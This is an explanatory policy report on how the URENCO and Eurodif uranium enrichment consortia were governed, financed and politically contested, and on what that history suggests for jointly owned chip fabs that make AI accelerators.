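# URENCO and Eurodif as Models for Jointly Owned Chip Fabs

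## Uranium enrichment, chip fabrication and why they are compared

Groups of states set up URENCO and Eurodif in the early 1970s to produce the enriched uranium that most nuclear power stations use as fuel. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded URENCO. France led Eurodif, with Italy, Spain, Belgium and, from 1975, Iran. Each venture spread the high cost of a militarily sensitive industry over several countries, and each had to settle who would run the plants, who would have access to the secret technology and who would get the product. The same questions now arise over fabs, the factories that make computer chips, because very few firms can make the chips used to train and run advanced AI models and a leading fab costs well over ten billion dollars.

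| | URENCO | Eurodif |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium; Iran joined in 1975 |
| Technology | Gas centrifuge | Gaseous diffusion |
| Plants | One in each member state, and later a fourth in the United States | One, at Tricastin in southern France |
| Who held the secrets | All three members | France alone held the key technology |
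| Who took the output | Customers under contract, inside and outside the member states | The members, in proportion to their shares |

Scheinman (2004), in *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an essay that dates from 1981, found that the governments behind URENCO and Eurodif acted mainly for economic, technical and commercial reasons rather than to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that neither venture required its members to give up their own enrichment research. Non-proliferation did play some part in URENCO. According to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert report for the UN's nuclear agency, its three governments believed that joint management and political oversight would keep the technology from spreading. They also put the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, which avoided the political trouble that an enrichment plant in West Germany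 would have caused.

URENCO's three founders had equal access to one another's centrifuge developments, while Eurodif's host, France, kept its technology from its partners. People often confuse these two secrecy arrangements. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, an industry reference page, calls the set-ups similar and describes URENCO's technology as closed to host countries and other shareholders, which is wrong for the three founders.

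### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, two isotopes (forms of the same element) that differ slightly in mass. Uranium-235 is the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 93%. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass. Operators first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, whose molecules are about one percent lighter when they contain uranium-235. A single machine separates these molecules only slightly, so a plant links many machines in a chain called a cascade.

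The customer usually supplies the uranium and pays the plant for the sorting. The unit of sale is the separative work unit, or SWU. For a quantity F of feed that a plant splits into a product P and a depleted remainder T (the "tails"), all in kilograms, the work is

SWU = P·V(x_p) + T·V(x_t) − F·V(x_f), with V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x / (1 − x)],

where each x is the share of uranium-235 in the stream concerned. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as a stream approaches purity in either isotope, so the formula measures how much more sorted the uranium is when it leaves than when it came in.

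In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates that, with tails of 0.3%, one kilogram of 5% reactor fuel takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.29 SWU. One kilogram of 93% weapons material takes 232 kilograms and 202 SWU. Most of that work comes at the beginning, when the plant removes the bulk of the uranium-238. Making the same kilogram of weapons material from 5% fuel takes 19.7 kilograms of fuel and only 58 more SWU, so by Holdren's figures 71% of the work was already done when the uranium was still ordinary reactor fuel.

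A large reactor uses about 146,000 SWU a year, and 25 kilograms of weapons material, roughly enough for one bomb of the more efficient implosion type, takes about 5,000. The capacity that fuels one power station could therefore supply nearly thirty such bombs a year. Both uses rely on the same machines, so whether a plant stays civilian depends on how its operators connect and run them and on who is in a position to check.

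### Diffusion and centrifuges

Two methods have worked on a commercial scale. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force the gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules pass through a little faster. Reaching reactor grade takes more than a thousand stages, with pumping at every one, and the World Nuclear Association puts the electricity use at about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. In a gas centrifuge, a cylinder spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, driving the heavier molecules towards the wall and leaving gas slightly richer in uranium-235 near the axis. Estimates of its electricity use range from 40–50 kilowatt-hours per SWU at the World Nuclear Association to 100–150 in Holdren's essay, and even the highest is about a seventeenth of the figure for diffusion.

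Eurodif's plant at Tricastin had a capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year. Each SWU took 2,500 kilowatt-hours, so the plant drew around 3,100 megawatts continuously at full output. *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, a French educational page from La Radioactivité, reports that the plant needed three or four of the neighbouring reactors to run at full capacity. Few countries could supply that much power, and a plant that used it could not be hidden.

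Centrifuges made it possible to enrich uranium for weapons without the huge power supply and large, conspicuous plant that gaseous diffusion required. Union Carbide, a contractor, warned the US Atomic Energy Commission of this as early as 1960. Its declassified study is in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Union Carbide estimated that a small weapons plant would need about four megawatts, compared with hundreds or even thousands for diffusion, and would fit in a modest building that outsiders would struggle to detect. It thought an advanced industrial country might produce weapons material within five years, and a non-industrial one in eight with foreign help. These were forecasts about a technology that barely existed, and Union Carbide knew of nobody who had run even two centrifuges connected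 together. Pakistan later confirmed the general point by enriching uranium for weapons with designs leaked from the Dutch part of URENCO.

The choice of method also shaped the two companies. A centrifuge plant is economic below two million SWU a year and can grow in steps, so URENCO's members could each have one. Diffusion, which Eurodif used, pays only in very large plants. As SIPRI's *A history of non-proliferation efforts* explains, France needed partners to put up capital and guarantee buyers for the output.

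### Why Europeans wanted their own plants

In the 1960s, Western European utilities bought their enriched uranium from the United States, which had worked to keep it that way. According to SIPRI, France sought British help with a diffusion plant in 1954, but the talks collapsed after the Americans objected, citing a wartime secrecy agreement. When six European countries later considered a joint plant, the United States offered them cheap fuel from its surplus capacity, which removed the reason to build one. France went ahead alone and built a plant at Pierrelatte for its weapons programme.

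By the end of the 1960s, Europeans worried about both depending on American enrichment and running short of it. In *French nuclear policy betwixt the United States and Europe*, an article in *Le Monde*, Vichney (1969) expected demand to outgrow the existing American plants by the 1980s. The worry about dependence was also well founded. The U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, an internal review that Henry Kissinger ordered in September 1974, described enrichment supply as a source of leverage over foreign nuclear programmes, since a customer that has to come back for fuel has a reason to keep its promises. By then the American plants had sold all their capacity and the government had stopped signing long-term contracts. This happened too late to explain why the Europeans began their own enrichment projects, but it gave them a good reason to continue.

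In 1966 West Germany and Italy proposed a common European plant, but neither Britain nor France would give the Germans access to its diffusion technology. Vichney complained that France refused even to exchange views. Britain then offered to develop centrifuges jointly, and the British, Dutch and West German governments announced their partnership at the end of 1968 and formalized it in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Italy and Belgium asked to join, but the three refused them. The motives were partly diplomatic. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a history drawn from official documents, argues that London limited the partnership to the Netherlands and West Germany to undermine France's leading role in Europe.

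Italy and Belgium became shareholders in Eurodif soon afterwards. France had changed course in 1969, when President Pompidou proposed European co-operation on enrichment at the Hague summit, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, a French Senate report (Genton, 1980). A study group on a European diffusion plant followed, and for a while it included the centrifuge states. They left in May 1973, and that November the remaining members turned the group into a company under French law. Sweden dropped out the next year and Iran took over its share. Even then the split was not quite final. According to Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament, the three URENCO governments invited France to discuss how to fit the rival projects together. The ventures stayed separate, which Genton still regretted in 1980.

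### The American offer of 1971

As the Europeans began to organise, the United States offered to share some of its technology with Britain, the European Communities and their member states, Canada, Australia and Japan (Hansard, 1971). It would deal only with groups of countries and refused Japan's request for separate talks, although an American official indicated that two or three countries would be enough (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs, *Cablegram from Embassy in Tokyo to Department of Foreign Affairs*, 1971).

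The terms Scheinman describes were unattractive. The partners would have to form a multinational consortium, accept international safeguards on the plant and its product, let American firms compete for the equipment orders and avoid competing directly with American enrichment. They would get only diffusion technology, while European interest was moving to centrifuges. People at the time called this buying a pig in a poke, because the partners had to commit to building the plant before they could see the classified information, including what they needed to judge whether the plant made economic sense.

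Scheinman writes that the Europeans rejected the offer because they would have had to commit before seeing what was on offer, which they took for a ploy to head off a competitor. They could accept multinational ownership. SIPRI instead reports that the Europeans were sceptical and that Washington then withdrew the offer because of disputes within the US government. Both accounts may well be true. In 1974 Kissinger made a better offer that included centrifuges and dropped the conditions the Europeans had objected to, but by then URENCO was under way and Eurodif was starting, and neither wanted the distraction.

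The episode is relevant to any later scheme in which one state holds a technology and others supply the money. France also withheld its key technology from its partners, but they still signed. They may have done so because France promised them a share of the output from a process already running at Pierrelatte, and had no American industry to protect.

### What a fab does

A fab makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Its machines lay down a film of material, project a pattern onto it with light, and etch away the parts the pattern marks. They repeat this cycle with other materials until the wafer carries billions of transistors and the wiring between them. The work takes hundreds of steps and several months. Most firms that design AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, own no fabs and pay a specialist manufacturer to make their chips.

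Some chips on every wafer fail because a speck of dust or a slightly misaligned layer can ruin one. The share that works is called the yield, and it largely determines whether a fab makes money. If a wafer has room for sixty large accelerators and only thirty work, each good chip costs twice as much to make as it would if all sixty worked. Engineers raise the yield through process know-how, which consists of the recipes and tool settings for each step, the measurements that show when a step is drifting, and the experience of staff who have seen the fault before. Without this know-how, a new owner can buy the same machines and still get low yields for years.

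Production of AI accelerators is hard to expand and easy to restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes a supply chain that responds slowly to demand and in which a few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography (the step that projects the patterns). Some stages have a single supplier, whereas the paper counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods subject to nuclear export controls. A state without a fab is thus in much the same position as a European government around 1970, dependent on foreign suppliers whose governments already use exports as an instrument of policy. Part-ownership of a fab would give it a claim on the output without having to cover the full cost. Joint ownership also appeals to people who worry about dangerous uses of AI, because owners who must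 agree on their customers could also agree to refuse some.

### The analogy and its main limit

Sastry and colleagues compare the two industries in an appendix. Uranium ore is processed into a concentrate, which is then enriched for use in reactors or weapons. Raw materials are made into chips, which are then used to train AI models of varying capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and their end products have both peaceful and harmful uses.

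Sastry and colleagues liken a chip to a single centrifuge, because the chip does the processing, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. By this analogy, a fab would correspond to the workshop that builds centrifuges rather than to the enrichment plant. URENCO, which made its own centrifuges, is therefore closer to the chip case than Eurodif, which never manufactured enrichment equipment.

They also concede that a capable AI model has far more uses than enriched uranium. Chips are harder than uranium to detect at a border because they give off no radiation. Anyone who gets a copy of a trained model can run it with far less computing power than its training took, whereas a stolen bomb design is of little use without fissile material. The owners of a fab could decide who gets chips, but they could not control a model once it had leaked.

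For ownership, the most important limit of the comparison is the difference between the products. Enriched uranium is a commodity that reactors use up, and one plant's 5% fuel is as good as another's. Customers have to keep buying it, which gave the United States its leverage. A chip works for years after delivery, so a supplier that cuts off a buyer withholds only future chips. Those chips would be better, though, because new generations outperform old ones within a few years. Sastry and colleagues expect this progress to weaken hardware controls as a given AI capability becomes cheaper to reach. The progress also makes a fab a different investment from an enrichment plant. Eurodif made its first deliveries in 1979, and in 2005 the same plant was still producing about eight million SWU a year by the same process. A fab that kept the same process for that long might find customers among makers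 of cars and household appliances, but it would have dropped out of the market for AI accelerators long before.

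## How the three URENCO governments share control

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set the rules for URENCO in the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed on 4 March 1970. It came into force on 19 July 1971 and still applies. The text, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), has seventeen short articles and two annexes, one on patents and one on secrecy. The three governments wanted a company that could compete with other suppliers, and each also wanted a say over where the technology and uranium went. They gave themselves vetoes over a fixed list of subjects and left other decisions to the company.

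### Equal partners in one venture

Article I commits the three states to work together on enriching uranium by centrifuge and on making the centrifuges. They do this through "joint industrial enterprises", the treaty's term for what became URENCO. Each state has the right to take part on equal terms with the other two, and can hold its share itself or nominate a company to hold it. The British and Dutch states own their shares. Two electricity companies own the German share, so the German government supervises URENCO without being a shareholder.

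Article III stops the members from competing with their joint enterprise. No member may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the enterprise or help anyone else to do so. A member that wants to start a new research programme for commercial purposes has to offer it to the enterprise first, and can go ahead alone only if the enterprise has not accepted within four months. The member must then offer the enterprise the results on fair terms and wait up to another four months before using them. In return, the enterprise has to try to meet every order from customers in the three countries.

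These restrictions apply only to commercial work. Article III has no clause on a state enriching uranium for its own armed forces, which would not involve a sale. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1970 and its two partners did not, so this omission was more useful to Britain than to the other two.

### The Joint Committee

Article II sets up the Joint Committee, through which the governments supervise the venture. Each government sends one representative, who has one vote and may bring advisers. The chair passes to another country every year, and the governments split the administrative costs equally. Every decision has to be unanimous. The committee's main powers are to decide on:

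- safeguards (the accounting and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted uranium to weapons), classification and security procedures;
- any transfer of information, licence or export of equipment or material to a place outside the three countries, which includes the enriched uranium itself;
- the legal documents that set up the joint enterprises, and any change in their composition;
- the sites of major installations;
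- research programmes that the three governments pay for jointly;
- questions about the meaning of the treaty that the company puts to it.

The committee can turn its decisions on these subjects into directives, which the company must carry out. Until URENCO had built its first 350,000 SWU of annual capacity, enough for two or three large reactors, the committee also had to approve any clause in a main contract that might have major financial implications. The permanent list of subjects does not include prices or ordinary business decisions.

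The committee must decide unanimously, so any one government can block an export to a fourth country, which needs the committee's approval. If a project doesn't need approval, a government that dislikes it would have to persuade the other two to act against it, and either of them could refuse. This makes it very hard to restrain one of the three members, because that member can vote against any action.

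### Peaceful use and safeguards

In Article VI, the three states make two promises. The first is that nothing from their collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state get nuclear weapons. The treaty defines such a state as one that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which includes West Germany and the Netherlands but not Britain. The second promise is that the joint enterprises will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. Neither promise covers what Britain might do by itself, or highly enriched uranium for other purposes, such as submarine reactor fuel.

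Article VII provides for checks on these promises. In 1970 the checks were inspections by Euratom (the European nuclear agency), the British government's own system of accounting for nuclear material, and whatever each state had agreed with the IAEA. When URENCO exports, equivalent international procedures must apply in the customer's country.

### Disputes and withdrawal

Under Article VIII, a disagreement about the treaty goes first to the Joint Committee and then to the governments. If neither settles it, any state involved can ask for arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. The arbitrators decide by majority and nobody can appeal, so arbitration is the only procedure in the treaty that could produce a ruling against a member's wishes. However, any other member can prevent the arbitration by objecting on security grounds. In a dispute about military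 enrichment, the state whose conduct was in question would have an obvious reason to object.

Article XV allowed any member to leave on one year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years, so the earliest a member could leave was July 1982. Under Article XVII, the promises about weapons, safeguards and secrecy remain in force after a member leaves, until the states agree on something to replace them.

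Leaving would be harder in practice. The IAEA expert group pointed out in 2005 that a departing state could keep the plant on its territory running under a new national company, but it would have difficulty building new capacity. After a reorganisation in 1993, URENCO concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany, so no member kept the whole process at home. The technology has since passed to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which is half owned by the French firm Orano, so a departing member would probably have to negotiate with France as well. No member has left, and the division of labour has given all three a stronger reason to stay than anything in Article XV.

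A fab owned by several states could divide its work the same way. Its members would become dependent on one another sooner, because chip processes go out of date much faster than centrifuges.

### Who owns URENCO and who decides what

URENCO is an English private company incorporated in August 1971. According to Urenco's *Governance* page, the British government owns a third of the shares through Enrichment Investments Limited, and the Dutch government owns a third through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland. The German utilities E.ON and RWE own the last third in equal parts through a holding company, Uranit UK Limited.

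| Level | Who takes part | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee | One representative of each government | Exports of uranium and technology, secrecy, safeguards, changes of ownership, sites of major plants |
| Shareholders | The British and Dutch state holding companies; E.ON and RWE through Uranit | Matters that the shareholder agreements and the company's constitution reserve for them |
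| Board | URENCO's directors | Key policies, strategy and overall control of the company |
| Executives | URENCO's managers | Daily operations, within the strategy that the board approves |

The board answers to the shareholders, and British company law requires its directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of the shareholders as a whole. The Joint Committee has no part in daily operations, although URENCO's executives meet with it from time to time. The board needs the committee's approval for any business decision that involves a subject on the committee's list.

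Britain and the Netherlands therefore have two ways of influencing URENCO, through the committee and through their shares. Germany officially has only the committee.

### Tracing an export contract

URENCO's sales to Ukraine show how these levels work together. In November 2023 the company agreed to keep supplying Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear power producer, with enriched uranium until 2035, with an option to continue until 2043. The industry report *UK to guarantee enriched uranium supplies to Ukraine* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes both this contract and a later British loan guarantee.

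URENCO's managers and board decide the commercial terms. The treaty gives the governments no vote on the price or on whether the contract makes business sense. But because Ukraine is outside the three member countries, the uranium cannot leave without the Joint Committee's unanimous approval. According to the IAEA group, the committee also considers whether a customer is suitable. Article VII then requires international safeguards on the material in Ukraine. The treaty does not specify whether the committee must vote on each shipment or can approve a customer for the length of a contract.

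One government can help a customer pay for URENCO's uranium, although all three must approve the export. In June 2026 the British government agreed to guarantee a £210 million loan to cover two years of supplies. It could do this without asking its partners because export finance is not on the Joint Committee's list.

### The Brazilian contract of 1975

In 1975 West Germany contracted to sell Brazil uranium that URENCO would enrich. Some of the uranium in reactor fuel turns into plutonium while the reactor runs, and a country that separates the plutonium from the spent fuel can use it in weapons. Brazil accepted international safeguards on the material, so inspectors could have reported on its plutonium stock. But as Scheinman describes it, the agreement set no limits on how Brazil could extract and store the plutonium, so it did not prevent Brazil from building up a stock.

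The Dutch government considered this inadequate. West Germany could not outvote the Dutch and had to negotiate a revised agreement with Brazil, under which any plutonium from URENCO's fuel would go into an acceptable international storage scheme.

None of the treaty's seventeen articles mentions plutonium, so the Dutch had no rule to invoke. But they could withhold consent to the export, and they used that power to bargain over what the customer would do with the fuel years after delivery. Scheinman regards the episode as evidence that multinational ownership can support non-proliferation, and adds that it did not disrupt URENCO's operations. West Germany, however, had to reopen an agreement with a foreign government to satisfy a partner. Conditions were also the most favorable for a veto, because the customer was outside the three countries and the sale required a unanimous vote.

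### The share sale that did not happen

By 2013 all of URENCO's owners were willing to sell. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains why. The British government wanted to reduce the national debt. E.ON and RWE had wanted to leave for over a decade, and Germany's decision in 2011 to give up nuclear power made them more determined. The Dutch government had preferred to keep the existing owners, but in May 2013 it agreed to sell on conditions. The company was worth around $15 billion by some estimates, and the press named possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

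The owners needed the Joint Committee's approval to sell to any buyer, wherever it came from. The committee decided by consensus, so any of the three governments could have blocked a sale. All three insisted that a sale protect the technology and guard against proliferation. The Dutch also wanted the governments to have permanent rights over the new owners, including the rights to approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, take away its voting rights and veto later share sales. The governments would also have had a say over new enrichment contracts and the appointment and dismissal of directors. Officials for the other shareholders and interested buyers replied that nobody would want the shares on those terms.

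In October 2013 the three governments were still negotiating, and an agreement seemed possible in November. No sale followed, and in 2026 the same two governments and two utilities still owned the company in the same proportions. The Dutch conditions may well have prevented the sale, but Hibbs and Rengifo wrote before the talks ended and could only report the disagreement.

Hibbs and Rengifo thought that a sale would carry little risk, because the governments rather than the shareholders are responsible for keeping the technology secret. Their argument is good on secrecy but weaker on what URENCO does for its own members, where the treaty gives the Joint Committee less power and a shareholder's vote can matter more. The Dutch demands therefore make sense, because the Dutch state could influence the company's business from within as an owner, but after selling it would have had only the treaty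 and any extra rights it had negotiated.

### The British request of 2026

On 29 June 2026 URENCO announced that the British government had formally asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program*, an analysis by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, explains the background. British submarine reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped producing highly enriched uranium in 1962 and has relied on the United States since. The United States ended its production in 1992 and has been drawing on old stocks for its navy, so Britain appears to be worried about future supplies.

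The request concerns two treaties. Almelo governs URENCO, and the Treaty of Cardiff (2005), which France also signed, governs ETC, the company that makes the centrifuges. Following the Panel's reading, their effect is roughly this:

| Possible step | Position under the treaties |
|---|---|
| URENCO makes weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons | Almelo forbids it in Article VI(2) |
| URENCO makes highly enriched uranium for submarine fuel at Capenhurst, its British plant | No ban; the plant would stay under safeguards, but Britain could legally withdraw the military material |
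| Britain builds a separate military plant with centrifuges from ETC | No ban, because the work is not commercial |
| Britain sells enrichment from a separate plant to power companies | Almelo forbids it in Article III(1) |
| Britain uses the technology outside URENCO to make uranium for its own weapons | No ban in Article VI, which restricts the joint enterprises and help to non-nuclear-weapon states |

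The Panel expects Britain to build a separate plant. Using Capenhurst would be legal, but the partners would probably refuse to let a company they founded for commercial enrichment run a military operation.

The legal position may be less clear than the Panel suggests. Article IV(2) of Almelo, which its analysis does not discuss, forbids members to use information transferred under the treaty for anything except the collaboration, unless the members agree otherwise. The Netherlands or Germany could argue that a purely British military plant falls outside the collaboration. Britain could answer that Article I defines the collaboration broadly, as enriching uranium by centrifuge, and that the plant would use ETC's equipment rather than information from its partners. An arbitrator might have to decide, but Britain could prevent that by objecting on security grounds.

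Press reports of the request are hard to reconcile. Drimble's *Bijzonder besluit* (2026), from a Dutch news aggregator, refers in its headline to low-enriched uranium for the British armed forces and in its text to an exceptional clause in the Treaty of Almelo. The treaty's articles grant Britain no military right. Britain has room to act because the drafters left the case out. The reference to low enrichment might mean that URENCO would supply ordinary reactor-grade uranium for a British plant to enrich further. Most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade would then already be done, and URENCO would never have handled weapons-grade material. Drimble's *Urenco to Enrich Uranium for British Military Program* (2026) reports that the decision cleared the way for using URENCO's uranium in nuclear weapons, which goes further than the stated request for reactor fuel.

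#### The Dutch answer

The Dutch foreign minister wrote to parliament on the day of URENCO's announcement. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, he explained that Britain had kept open the possibility of using URENCO's technology for national defence when the company was founded, and that URENCO had to cooperate. The cabinet considered the British plan good for the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies. In an accompanying memo, the government found the request compatible with both the Treaty of Almelo and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and declined to give more details. It gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval.

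The Panel could not establish whether anyone had put the British reservation in writing in 1970. It is also unclear why URENCO would have to cooperate. The treaty provision most likely to require this is the duty to try to meet orders from customers in the member countries, since Article III does not limit it to civilian customers. But that duty covers enrichment services and would hardly oblige anyone to supply centrifuges for a separate British plant. If the Dutch government really had no choice, its opinion of the plan would not matter. Since it endorsed the plan, the letter reads more like consent than acknowledgement of an obligation.

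#### Where the partners could still refuse

The Joint Committee cannot easily stop the project. Its power over exports applies only to destinations outside the three countries, and Britain is one of the three. The committee for the Treaty of Cardiff also has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member. The treaty guarantees the supply of centrifuges, but in the Panel's view the guarantee would not extend to a military plant.

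The remaining way to block supply to Britain is through the companies. URENCO and Orano each own half of ETC, and the Panel argues that the Netherlands, Germany or France could instruct its representatives there to vote against supplying Britain. France has the strongest position because Orano is French, but it is also the least likely to object, since its own enrichment plant uses ETC's centrifuges and supplies uranium for French naval reactors. The Netherlands and Germany would have to act through URENCO, in which each country's shareholders own only a third. Whether a third is enough depends on voting rules that the Panel does not set out. Germany's position was weaker still, because E.ON and RWE owned its third and the government would have had to persuade them first.

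A vote inside ETC would be an internal company matter, and the Panel doubts that the public would learn much about it. Any objection in 2026 to making uranium for a member's navy would have had to go through company votes, whereas in 1975 the Dutch could use a formal veto against the export that West Germany had arranged under the Brazilian contract.

#### Germany's position since July

Germany had made no public statement on the request when the Panel published its analysis. In August, Wyputta (2026) asked in *Deutscher Urananreicherer*, an article for the newspaper *taz*, whether the German government could veto what he called the creeping militarisation of URENCO. Under the treaty alone, it probably could not, unless some part of the project needs the Joint Committee's approval.

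The German government was planning to buy the German third of the company. *Militärische Interessen* (2026), a post on the anti-nuclear blog umweltFAIRaendern, reports that the plan became known on 12 November during a session on the federal budget. *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026), a Dutch report on Nieuws.nl based on the German newspaper *Welt*, gives the price as four billion euros, which would value URENCO at about twelve billion. The ministries and the two utilities declined to comment.

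The reports emphasize different motives. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026), a news report, cited geostrategic reasons and suggested that the government might also want URENCO for military purposes. Stenlund's *Tysklands energiplan* (2026) relayed an account from the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, whose government sources wanted to secure European control of a strategically important company with a central role in Britain's nuclear deterrent. Critics attacked the plan at once, and Wyputta's *Atomare Rüstung* (2026) described it as Germany's entry into the nuclear arms race.

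Article I already entitles Germany to hold its own share. The Joint Committee would probably still have to approve the change, since ownership is on its list. The purchase would give the German government the shareholder's vote it lacked in the summer, and so a way to influence URENCO's decisions in ETC. It could use that vote to block or support the British project. The sources in *Handelsblatt* cite the British deterrent as a reason to secure the company, so support seems more likely.

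### How well the division of powers has worked

The IAEA expert group judged in 2005 that URENCO was a good model for multinational ventures. It thought the company had shown that governments can keep political decisions separate from business ones, and that doing so had never disrupted plant operations. Scheinman had reached a similar conclusion in 1981. He traced the idea to Eurochemic, an earlier European venture for reprocessing spent fuel, where a committee of governments handled shared political concerns and stayed out of operations.

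URENCO became one of the world's largest enrichment suppliers even though each of its three governments held a veto. By the end of 2012, it had 16.9 million SWU of annual capacity and nearly 30% of the world market, as Hibbs and Rengifo report. The three governments had also agreed on treaties with the United States and France when URENCO wanted to expand.

But keeping politics out of the business did not help the partners resolve their industrial disagreements. According to the IAEA group's own history, they failed to settle on a single centrifuge design because each had already spent heavily on its own design. In 1974 they let each shareholder develop its technology separately, and through the late 1970s and the 1980s URENCO operated as three national companies in partnership.

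Requiring all three governments to agree has also caused problems. West Germany had to renegotiate with Brazil, and the 2013 sale fell through after the governments disagreed over its terms. The Dutch parliament debated the Treaty of Cardiff for two years before ratifying it, while Britain and Germany ratified it quickly. A slow, cautious procedure may be worthwhile for a plant that could supply material for bombs. Delays would be more expensive for a fab's owners, because their process would soon be out of date.

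The British request exposed a more serious weakness than delay. The drafters concentrated on outsiders and the joint company, and paid little attention to what a nuclear-armed member might do with the technology at home. The other two governments cannot fix this alone, because Article XIII requires every member to accept an amendment in writing, so Britain would have to agree to restrict itself. They would have needed to settle the question in 1970, when Britain still wanted their signatures. States founding a joint fab would have the same opportunity, and would have to decide at the start whether a member may order chips for its own armed forces without the others' consent.

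The request also blurred the distinction that the IAEA group admired, because Britain was a supervisor of URENCO, one of its owners and a prospective military customer. If Germany completes its purchase, URENCO's three shareholders will be the same governments that sit on the Joint Committee. The board would still have its legal duty to the company, but no private owner would be left to object if the governments put their military interests first.

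## How URENCO's plants were paid for

The three governments always had equal votes over URENCO, but they did not always split the cost of its plants equally. At first they planned to divide the cost of each plant three ways, wherever it stood. By 1981 the country hosting a plant paid about nine-tenths of its cost. Since the 1990s a single company has paid for all the plants, mostly from its own earnings and borrowing.

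According to the IAEA expert group, each partner could have secured its own fuel by developing centrifuges alone, but not at a competitive price. Together they could share the costs, supply their own reactors first and then sell enrichment to other countries.

### From equal thirds to national plants

The partners at first applied their equal rights under the Treaty of Almelo to every plant separately, so that each would own a third and invest a third. Scheinman describes two later revisions that moved most of the cost to the host country. For an imaginary plant costing 300 million, the division would have been:

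| Arrangement | Host country pays | Other two together pay |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 100 million | 200 million |
| From the mid-1970s | 200 million | 100 million |
| By 1981 | 270 million | 30 million |
| Single group, after 1993 | Nothing directly: URENCO pays, and its three shareholding blocks bear the cost equally | Nothing directly |

Scheinman attributes the first revision to disagreements about when to build new plants and how to market their output. He does not record which partner took which side, but splitting the cost into equal thirds could cause such disputes. A country that needed little new fuel had to pay a third of the cost of a plant its neighbour wanted at once, and would share the loss if orders did not come. Charging the host two-thirds moved much of that risk to the country that stood to gain most.

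The partners also had to decide which plant would fill each order. URENCO had a rule for allocating contracts in rotation, and Scheinman notes that one could see it as a way to delay building a plant in West Germany as long as possible. A country that got fewer orders would have a weaker case for new capacity.

The partners' competing centrifuge designs made it even harder to share costs. After they gave up on a common design in 1974, splitting costs equally might have obliged Britain and the Netherlands to pay two-thirds of the cost of a German plant that used neither of their designs. Scheinman gives no separate reason for the later move to 90%, but the partners were still developing their technology separately, so the same disagreements probably continued.

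As the host countries paid more, they took over more of the management, and Scheinman judged the plants far less multinational than the founders had intended. The governments' votes did not change, so if the two non-host partners split their 10% share equally, each could still veto exports of a plant's uranium while paying for only 5% of the plant. The IAEA group gives the same sequence of formulas but draws on Scheinman's essay, so the dates come largely from one account.

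### Orders that URENCO had to meet

Article III(1)(b) of the treaty protected a partner that needed more enrichment than the others wanted to finance (UK government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). URENCO had to try to meet orders from the three countries. It was obliged to meet an order, even if it had to install new capacity, once the customer's government or companies in that country agreed to supply whatever part of the extra money URENCO and the other governments would not.

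Suppose a Dutch power company had placed an order that required 100 million in new centrifuges. If URENCO could raise 60 million and Britain and West Germany offered nothing, URENCO would have had to accept the order once the Dutch side agreed to pay the remaining 40 million. The other two countries did not have to invest, but they could not block the Dutch fuel supply by refusing. The later formulas applied a similar principle to whole plants.

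Customers outside the three countries could not use the guarantee, and the Joint Committee still had to approve any major new site unanimously. A single partner could therefore obstruct even a fully financed order if URENCO needed a major new site to fill it.

The committee's early power over the financial terms of main contracts lasted until URENCO had built 350,000 SWU of annual capacity, so slow construction would have prolonged it. That threshold was low; URENCO is now adding twice as much capacity to a single existing building in the United States.

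### What the states contributed

The three states supported centrifuge development before URENCO could cover its own costs, but the record is too incomplete to give a total. The partners were already spending heavily on their own designs before they founded the company, and the treaty then provided for joint government grants for research.

In December 2000 USEC, the American enrichment company, complained that European suppliers were selling uranium unfairly in the United States. A subsidy investigation followed. According to the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, USEC and its fellow petitioners alleged that the British and Dutch state companies had subsidised URENCO through their one-third stakes and through shareholder loans.

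The US Department of Commerce's December 2001 fact sheet on its final decision, *Low Enriched Uranium*, put the subsidy at 2.26% for imports from URENCO's three countries and 13.21% for imports from France. Two months later, an amended finding in the Federal Register listed one of the benefits as a Dutch regional investment payment to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, which holds the Dutch third of URENCO.

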